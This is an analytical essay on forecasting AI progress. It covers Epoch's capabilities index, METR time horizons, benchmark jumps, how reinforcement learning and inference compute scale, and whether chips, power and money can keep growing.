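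A second break is possible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Globaïa's summary, METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has about doubled. The benchmark evidence uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI and includes unreleased models, and METR says that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. If the estimate is right and other laboratories are speeding up similarly, the 15-points-a-year line should start to underestimate progress.

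### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is easier to interpret than an ECI score. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. For each model, it then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

In the METR results that Epoch AI analysed, GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019 and GPT-4 about five minutes in March 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 19 minutes in June 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 49 minutes in November 2025. The horizon doubled every 5.7 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4, every 8.4 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and every 4.3 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. Progress roughly doubled in speed between the last two periods. Epoch fitted the whole series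 and found a smaller acceleration of about 40% from October 2024, because progress before GPT-4 was also quite fast.

METR's figures have changed with its methods. Its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 minutes in the earlier results to 214 minutes in *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update. That update put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months over the longer record. In March METR corrected an assumption, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time have mostly been around four months.

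These differences in doubling time greatly change forecasts, even among forecasters who agree that growth is exponential. Over a year, a four-hour horizon would grow to about 13 hours if it doubled every seven months, 32 hours if it doubled every four months, and 69 hours if it doubled every 89 days.

The ECI and the time horizons roughly agree. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. At 15.5 points a year, the horizon would double every 3.9 months, and at the old rate of 8.3 points, every 7.2 months. But METR can no longer measure the newest models well. Its interval for Opus 4.5 already ran from under 2 hours to over 20. According to Globaïa, the longest horizon in the series is now roughly 17 hours, from April 2026, and METR considers anything above 16 hours less reliable. There are too few long tasks to show whether the trend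 has continued since.

### Jumps on individual benchmarks

Scores on individual tests have been much less regular. In July 2025, Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. Tier 4 had 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch then found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. On that version, GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, Fable 5 scored 88%, and Astra solved all but one problem in September, scoring 97.6%.

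The 5% and 97.6% scores come from different versions of the test, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of the rise. But the last three scores come from the same version, and they show a rise of more than 20 points between models released about four months apart.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. It consists of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September the Foundation tested Astra twice. With the Foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between the environment and the model, Astra scored 62.7%. With a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory, it scored 99.9%. The change of harness alone added 37 points, more than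 the frontier had gained between March and July.

A steady rise in capability can produce jumps like these, as with the 20-step task, and the jumps come at different times on different tests. A forecaster could correctly predict that the ECI will reach 170 by the end of 2026, as Epoch's line projects, and still have little idea which test scores will jump next.

### Forecasters' record

Experts have often predicted AI progress less accurately than a straight-line extrapolation of past trends. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists gave it an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the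 Institute reported that the median expert on its current panel again seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

Other forecasters have overestimated the pace of progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate AI research within a few years. The project later graded its predictions for 2025 and found that the quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

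Forecasters can't fairly be faulted for not simply using the ECI. The 2022 panel made its predictions before the bend, when extrapolating the earlier trend would also have given results that were far too low. *AI 2027* assumed that progress would accelerate, which a straight line can't show. If the trend bends upward again, that forecast may look better in two years than it does now.

### How much of the gain came from compute

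A steady trend could come from steady growth in compute, from better methods and data, or from both. To separate them, researchers usually write something like

capability = k × log₁₀(training compute × efficiency)

where k is the number of points a model gains from ten times the compute. Efficiency covers everything that lets a developer reach the same score with less, including better text. Two models with equal compute and different scores then differ in efficiency. If a developer enlarges a model without changing anything else, the gain in its score gives an estimate of k. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper by Anson Ho and colleagues on which the ECI rests, uses the common scale to make this kind of estimate. Epoch AI says that Google DeepMind funded that work and that its researchers took part.

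Epoch's tables allow a rough estimate of k, the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on the same amount of text, so the 70-billion-parameter model used about ten times the compute of the 7-billion-parameter model, and it scores 15 points higher. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the one with 405 billion parameters used 50 times the compute of the one with 8 billion and scores under 14 points higher, or about 8 points per tenfold increase. So k is perhaps 8 to 15, though it may be lower for large models, since most of the Llama 3.1 gain came before 70 billion parameters.

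The next table combines Epoch's estimates of training compute with its September 2026 scores.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 125.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.2 |
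| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 146.9 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, compute roughly tripled and the score rose by 24 points. With k between 8 and 15, the extra compute accounts for 4 to 7 of those points. The other 17 to 20 must have come from better methods, better data, RL and longer reasoning. Epoch's interval for GPT-5's compute runs from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the top of that range, compute would account for 8 to 15 points, possibly more than half of the gain.

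The first four models are stronger evidence for the same point. Their training compute rose by only 40%, yet their scores rose by 21 points in 17 months, about as fast as the frontier. DeepSeek built R1 by adding reinforcement learning and fine-tuning to V3. This increased training compute by less than a fifth and added nearly 7 points, about half a year of progress at the recent rate.

Some of this is misleading, however. The later models in the group produce long reasoning before they answer, so they use more inference compute, which these training estimates leave out. Distillation also lets a developer benefit from compute counted in somebody else's total. Epoch reports some evidence that developers of open models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matches Grok 4 on the ECI with under a hundredth of the compute, but its METR horizon was 54 minutes and Grok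 4's was 110 minutes. The extra compute may have improved performance on long tasks in a way that most benchmarks don't measure.

### Whether better methods need scale to pay off

Dividing progress into compute and methods assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, gives good reasons to doubt this. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed the main innovations from small models one at a time and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Judging by other papers, the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of ten.

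Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with Transformers. The team trained both at several sizes and found that the Transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, so its initially small advantage became large. After accounting for this, the team could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^−0.10 with an old design and as C^−0.12 with a new one, and the two are equally good at 10¹⁶ FLOP. To match the new design trained with C, the old one needs more compute by a factor of

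(C/10¹⁶)^0.2

That figure is about 4 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 40 at 10²⁴ and 100 at 10²⁶, so the same invention is worth 25 times as much to a frontier laboratory as to a university with a few chips.

For the large-model view, this means some of the progress people credit to clever algorithms depended on compute, because the Transformer would have been a modest improvement if nobody had built large ones. It also makes a halt in compute growth more serious, since future inventions might then bring smaller gains. The finding mostly counts against the specialist view. If the large efficiency gains came at large scale, better architecture has improved small models much less than the usual averages suggest, and a forecast that jobs will move to smaller models at the average rate may be too optimistic. But Gundlach's team studied pretraining up to 2023. Small models also improve through selected data, distillation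 and RL, and the jump from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 came after 2023.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's releases in 2025 are the clearest case of the trend continuing without a larger pretraining run. The AI news site Transformer reported in its 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that each earlier GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to follow that pattern. But GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, disappointed many people, and Epoch estimates that OpenAI then used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

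GPT-4.5 was a decent result for pretraining. It scores 137.6 on the ECI, nearly 9 points above GPT-4o from the previous May and two points above Epoch AI's trend line for models that don't reason at length. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had reached 142.7 two months earlier. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believes OpenAI also thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which the company would have seen as a disaster.

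GPT-5 then scored 150 with less pretraining. Epoch AI found dramatic improvements from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and again from GPT-4 to GPT-5, on the benchmarks people cared about in each period. There is no common measure to show that the two steps were equally large, but the second clearly didn't require another hundredfold increase in compute.

*Transformer* gives two reasons why OpenAI didn't make the larger run. The first is that OpenAI needed its chips to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You estimated that it had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a 10²⁷ FLOP training run would have taken at least 200,000 of them, probably many more, for months. The second is that RL on existing models offered similar gains for a small fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that pretraining was on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran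 out.

This explanation is plausible, and it makes GPT-5 weaker evidence against scaling than it first seems. A company that skips a large run because it can get cheaper improvements elsewhere hasn't shown that the large run would fail. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-5's later training would have worked on a model as large as GPT-4.5. The episode does rule out the forecast that each advance at the frontier will come from a larger pretraining run. It also does little to support the specialist view, because GPT-5 was a general model.

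Grok 4 is the opposite case. It scored about three points lower than GPT-5, even though xAI seems to have used several times as much compute as OpenAI. Outside estimates of the total differ widely. Some observers told Transformer that xAI had relied on brute force and lacked the other labs' algorithmic improvements. The two models differ too much for this comparison to show how much the extra compute helped, but an outsider who ranked them on compute alone would have put them in the wrong order.

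### Whether the 2026 leaders returned to larger pretraining

According to Transformer, Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to resume the growth in pretraining and use more compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You didn't expect a new run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. This fits what Epoch's researchers expected, but it doesn't show how much compute the model used.

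Astra's price is weak evidence that it came from a bigger pretraining run. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, reports that Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol and scores 6 points higher on the company's own index. Astra also scores about 6 points higher than Sol on the ECI, a gain made in eight weeks, when the trend would have added about two points. A larger model costs more to run, so a bigger pretraining run would explain both the higher price and the unusually large gain. But a company with the best model can also charge more for it, and new training methods could produce the same gain.

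Longer running time doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. The times come from OpenAI's simulations, and a result on one test is weak evidence about other tests.

No estimate of training compute appears to be public for Astra or for the other closed models that led in 2026. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size, and it has since replaced the model with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. A comment under Epoch AI's announcement of the ECI had already noted that compute figures are scarce for recent closed models. The 2026 records are therefore good evidence that the trend over time held, but nobody outside the companies can yet check whether they fit a law that predicts performance from inputs such as compute.

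## Whether reinforcement learning and longer reasoning scale predictably

The pretraining laws have terms for parameters and tokens of text, but none for RL or for the reasoning a finished model does before it answers. This mattered little until 2024, because developers spent nearly all their training compute on pretraining. RL compute has since grown very fast from a small base. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on RL for its R1-Zero model, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. It also reports that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

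So a person can accept every pretraining scaling law and still doubt that frontier AI will keep improving predictably, or think pretraining is nearly exhausted and still expect steady gains from more compute.

### How RL on checkable tasks works

Suppose a developer wants a pretrained model to get better at mathematics and has thousands of problems with known answers. A typical method goes like this:

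1. The training program gives the model a problem and has it write 16 solutions, each with its reasoning. The model picks tokens partly at random, so the solutions differ.
2. A checker compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward. If four of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
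4. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right solutions slightly more probable and those in the wrong solutions slightly less probable. It limits how far any one adjustment can go.
5. It repeats this with new problems and the updated model, often for thousands of steps.

The model learns nothing from a problem that it always solves or always fails, because every attempt then gets the group's average score. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of containing a success. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, the chance is about 1.6%. RL therefore needs a model that is already fairly competent, as well as a reliable checker that takes few resources to run.

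### An S-curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments to find out whether the results follow a curve. They trained mainly on mathematics problems, held back 1,000 of them, and regularly measured the share of attempts that succeeded on those. For a fixed model and training set, they fitted

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

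where C is the RL compute so far and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With an invented starting score of 20% and a ceiling of 60%, the formula gives:

| RL compute | Score if B = 1 | Score if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of C_mid | 33% | 28% |
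| C_mid | 40% | 40% |
| 2 × C_mid | 47% | 52% |
| 4 × C_mid | 52% | 58% |
| 10 × C_mid | 56% | 60% |

A developer in the last column that has reached four times C_mid would gain only two more points from using two and a half times as much compute. It would do better to raise the ceiling, which Khatri and colleagues did in several ways, including using larger batches of problems, longer reasoning during training and a larger model. In one set of runs, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, though the same change made little difference to an 8-billion-parameter model once they had combined all their best choices. So a ceiling applies to one combination of model, problems and method, and is weak evidence about RL in general. Khatri and colleagues also found that methods that look better early can have lower ceilings, as Sutton's history of AI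 would suggest.

The study's largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest. For Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts that uses 17 billion parameters per token, the study fitted a curve to the first 16,000 hours and used it to predict performance up to 45,000. Three runs of the same recipe gave performance ceilings within about two points of one another.

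These forecasts are good, but they extrapolate only by a factor of two or three within a single run, and the developer has to complete a third to a half of that run first. OpenAI, by contrast, forecast GPT-4's pretraining loss from models trained with a ten-thousandth of the compute. Khatri and colleagues also got their close fits from stable training recipes, and some of the alternatives they tried broke down in longer runs.

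The ceiling is also hard to estimate early in a run. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted the S-curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to two RL runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both fitted almost perfectly. They then nearly doubled the compute. The model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were accurate for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but much less accurate for coding and planning.

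### What pretraining contributes to RL

A developer would like to know before starting RL how far it will take a given model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and used RL on puzzles. For 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they fitted

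score = f(pretraining loss) + g(parameters, tokens) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

where C_ref is a reference amount of RL compute, f gives the score at that amount, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, in almost exactly the order of their losses (a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in size). Models pretrained on more text also improved faster during RL. When the researchers repeated the experiment in mathematics, with checkpoints of a single 1-billion-parameter language model, they saw the same pattern.

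This lends the large-model view some support where it seemed weakest, because it suggests that RL builds on pretraining instead of replacing it. Shen and colleagues estimate that the best share of compute for RL rises with the budget, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million. Khatri and colleagues' results also support this view, since Scout overtook the smaller model's final score with a sixth of the RL compute. But the chess experiments are tiny by frontier standards, and nobody has published a similar scaling law for a frontier model.

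### Longer reasoning and bigger budgets

A user can use inference compute on one long attempt, in which the model explores, checks its work and corrects mistakes, or on many separate attempts. The benefit of separate attempts is easy to calculate. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, ten independent attempts will include at least one correct answer 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But a person or program has to recognise the correct answer.

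The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much the limit on tokens affects measured capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports a curve for each model instead of a single score. Models solved about 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

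Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million also lengthened the best recent models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had previously estimated that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months under the smaller limit. At that pace, the increase equals about 13 months of progress. Newer models gained more from the larger limit, so the trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. Two forecasters extrapolating from the same models could therefore disagree substantially if their tests used different token limits.

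McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's technical paper, give the gains for six models on five tests outside cybersecurity:

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
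| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software tests gained little because their usual token limits were already high. AISI reports that performance on them rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, however, a 600-fold increase in tokens had almost no effect. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

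The paper's scoring was generous. A model could submit up to 999 answers and got credit if any of them was right, and in half the runs it was told whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with that feedback and 9 without it. A user who doesn't know the answer would gain less than either figure suggests, because the model may move from a correct answer to a wrong one. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so the gain there amounts to about one and a half problems per model. More inference compute raises scores fairly smoothly on many tasks, but the size of the gain depends on the task and on what feedback the model gets.

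### Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference

Toby Ord, who called pretraining's scaling predictable but poor, thinks RL scales even worse. In October 2025 he compared two OpenAI charts of o1's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He estimated that going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times as much compute. On these figures, 10 times as much RL compute improves the score about as much as three times as much inference compute.

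Suppose a company has spent $100 million on pretraining a model and $1 million on RL, and will spend $300 million running it until a successor replaces it. Increasing RL tenfold would cost another $9 million, while tripling the reasoning tokens would give the same gain for another $600 million. The next tenfold increase in RL would cost $90 million, which is still cheaper than the extra tokens. The one after that would cost $900 million, which is more than the extra tokens, and would raise the total training bill from $200 million to $1.1 billion.

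Ord concluded that the industry was close to the end of cheap RL. Each step between early GPT generations took about 100 times the pretraining compute, and he estimated that an equally large gain from RL would take roughly a million times the RL compute. Further progress from compute would then come mostly from inference, which a company has to pay for at every use. He was more moderate in early 2026, when he wrote in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* that he expected a bit of slowdown that year, "though not necessarily much". He thought developers could still increase RL compute tenfold before it matched pretraining, and could then increase it tenfold again.

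Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts much of this but objects that there is little data on RL and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. The objection is strong because Ord read his exchange rate from a few charts, mostly about one competition, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts. Khatri and colleagues' experiments also show that the RL method changes both the performance ceiling and how quickly training approaches it, so no single rate is likely to last. Epoch AI adds that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly, so users may not have to pay the higher cost of inference for long.

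Another reply concerns what should count as spending more on inference. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asked whether costs are rising along with METR's lengthening time horizons. If an agent does a one-hour job for $3 when a person would charge $100, and later does a ten-hour job for $30 when a person would charge $1,000, the second job takes ten times the compute but still costs 3% as much as hiring the person. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the ratio of agent cost to human cost hadn't risen across successive frontier models at their 50% horizons. Even when Redwood limited the agent's spending to 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon doubled about every three months.

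AISI's data should help settle this, but its published summary is hard to interpret. AISI reports that the tokens a task needs rise as human time to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, which would mean that longer tasks need no more tokens per human hour than shorter ones. Yet it also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long one millions and a week-long one billions. These rounded examples suggest that token use rises much faster than human time, since an hour is 60 times as long as a minute but takes roughly 1,000 times as many tokens. AISI has not yet published the detailed analysis.

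The Epoch Capabilities Index was still on trend in September 2026, without the slowdown that Ord expected. But this result can't confirm or refute his exchange rate, because outsiders don't know how much of the gain came from RL.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

RL might teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it might make the model reliably solve problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these effects by comparing pass@1, the success rate on one attempt, with pass@N, the share of problems the model solves at least once in N attempts.

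RL can raise a model's pass@1, its average chance of solving a problem in one attempt, while lowering its pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 45%, but its pass@1024 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%. Yue and colleagues reported this kind of reversal in 2025, and *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes the view that grew from such results, in which pretraining supplies the successful reasoning and RL makes it more frequent.

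Cheng and colleagues most often found the same reversal when they trained Qwen and Gemma models on 48,000 mathematics problems. One exception was BoxNet, a task the original Qwen model rarely solved, where RL raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. They also compared the strategies in 16 solutions per question before and after RL. The trained model used fewer strategies on average, 2.66 instead of 3.24, but 12.7% of its solutions used a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16.

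That last figure is weak evidence of invention, because 16 solutions are a small sample. A strategy that the original model used 3% of the time would be missing from such a sample 61% of the time. A rise in pass@1024 doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned something new either. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to nearly 100%.

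In chess, Shen and colleagues could look at the probability of each move directly. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. For all but the smallest models, RL barely raised pass@16, and additional pretraining often had a larger effect.

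Forecasters need to distinguish a rare ability from an absent one, even though a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts is useless to most users. If RL mainly amplifies what pretraining supplies, its gains should run out unless pretraining also improves. The evidence from short RL runs leans towards amplification, with exceptions where the starting model almost always failed. Longer runs may differ, as other researchers have reported that prolonged RL widens the range of problems a model can solve. *Primitives and Paths* warns that success over many attempts is an imperfect measure of reasoning, perhaps partly because a model with a thousand guesses can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning.

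### Whether skills carry over

If RL on mathematics made a model better at law, a developer could train on problems whose answers are easy to check and improve the model in other fields too. In 2025, Huan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics carried over to other work more broadly than fine-tuning on worked solutions did. In 2026, Cheng and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems from the same source and got more mixed results. Mathematics scores always rose, but on many other tasks, Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions after identical RL training. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding without improving everything else.

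They explain this by treating reasoning as two stages, in which the model picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL makes the model more likely to pick strategies that worked on the training problems, even on other tasks that look similar. If algebra works on the training problems, the model will try algebra more often elsewhere, which helps on a task that algebra can solve and hurts on one that needs an exhaustive search. The explanation fits the results, but it depends on simplifying assumptions, and a developer could rarely use it to predict which tasks will suffer.

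So developers can't count on RL in mathematics and code to improve other skills, and probably have to train many of those skills separately. When Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together, both scores followed predictable curves. A frontier model trained with RL on coding, mathematics and computer use may therefore be partly a collection of specialists sharing one set of parameters. That would be consistent with the lack of acceleration on WeirdML.

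This makes the large-model and specialist views harder to separate. A supporter of specialists can fairly argue that the recent gains came partly from narrow training, and that a firm with good problems and a reliable checker in its own field could do the same. But the shared base model still matters, because better-pretrained models gained more from RL in the chess and mathematics experiments. These experiments also don't show what happens when a laboratory trains one very large model on thousands of different kinds of task, which might produce broader skills than 48,000 mathematics problems did.

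## Whether chips, power, data and money can keep growing

A scaling law gives the loss or score that a model should reach with a certain amount of compute, but not when a developer will have that much. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 5). If growth slows to twofold a year, it takes 6.6 years. In the slower case, a forecaster who had assumed fivefold growth would predict the improvement almost four years too early, even if the scaling law was exactly right.

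The ECI would slow less than that, because more compute explains only part of its rise. If ten times the training compute adds 8 to 15 points, fivefold annual growth in compute adds roughly 6 to 10 points a year, and twofold growth adds 2 to 5. Slowing from fivefold to twofold growth would therefore take 3 to 6 points a year off a trend of about 15, if methods kept improving at the same rate. Methods might improve more slowly, because researchers need compute for their experiments and Gundlach's team found that the largest efficiency gains appeared only at scale.

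### Training runs are outgrowing the supply of chips

Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on more than 500 machines. They found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because developers built larger clusters. For frontier language models alone, Epoch AI estimates fivefold growth since 2020. Its estimates for other quantities are lower:

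| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in frontier training runs | 5-fold (90% interval 4 to 6) | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's total computing power | about 4-fold | 2023 to 2025 |
| Record for a single data centre | 3.3-fold | since August 2024 |
| World's installed AI computing power | 3.3-fold | since 2022 |
| New capacity added each quarter | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |

New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, and the latest growth rate is much lower. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing further, but they aren't statistically significant.

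Training runs can grow faster than the world's stock of chips only by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, a frontier run at the time used about 2.5% of installed capacity. If no single run can take more than a quarter, that share can grow at most tenfold. With runs growing fivefold a year and the stock 2.5-fold, the share would reach that limit in 3.3 years, around the end of 2028. If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year instead, the share would reach the limit in early 2031. After that, training runs could grow only as fast as the stock.

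Whole companies face the same limit. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would be using about 80% of that total within five years.

Planned data centres may not grow as fast as the recent trend. On Epoch AI's list, the largest data centre in July 2026 was due to be SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with computing power equivalent to 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. The largest planned for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have the equivalent of 3.7 million. At that rate, the computing power of the largest site would double every ten months, compared with every seven months since 2024. But the list may be missing projects that companies haven't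 announced, so it probably understates what they will build by 2028.

### Power, chips and memory

In Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues asked how much electricity a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need. They started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips with a power demand of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times the compute. They expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and the run to last three times as long:

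27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 MW

This is about half a percent of American generating capacity, so delivering the electricity to one place is harder than generating it. Very few factories use more than a gigawatt (1,000 MW). When Amazon wanted 960 MW from the nuclear plant beside one of its sites, two utilities tried to cap the supply at 300 MW because they thought Amazon was avoiding its share of the grid's costs. The most recent American power stations above 3 GW took around five years to build.

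AI developers can avoid some of this by spreading a training run over several sites. Anthropic is already adding capacity at five new data centres of 168 to 430 MW each, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Working with several data-centre developers lets it use grid connections and permits they already hold. AI data centre capacity at a single site also passed 1 GW in 2026. But *AI in 2030* projects that the largest runs will need about 10 GW by 2030, and says that anything beyond a few gigawatts might be logistically impossible by then.

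Chip production looks less likely to stop growth before 2030. Sevilla and colleagues thought manufacturers could supply 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run by then, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. Companies had sold about 20 million in total by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 400 million in 2029, and a training run of the size Sevilla and colleagues described would need a quarter of those chips.

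Supply is tight. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing three- to fourfold. The hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% that year. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A shortage of either memory or processors limits how many AI chips a manufacturer can ship.

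### The money, and the revenue that has to justify it

A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. To cover running costs and recover the construction cost in five years, the owner needs about $8.5 billion of income a year before interest. Spending on AI data centres and chips was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Recovering one year of that spending over five years would take about $200 billion of income a year, although buildings and power equipment last longer than five years.

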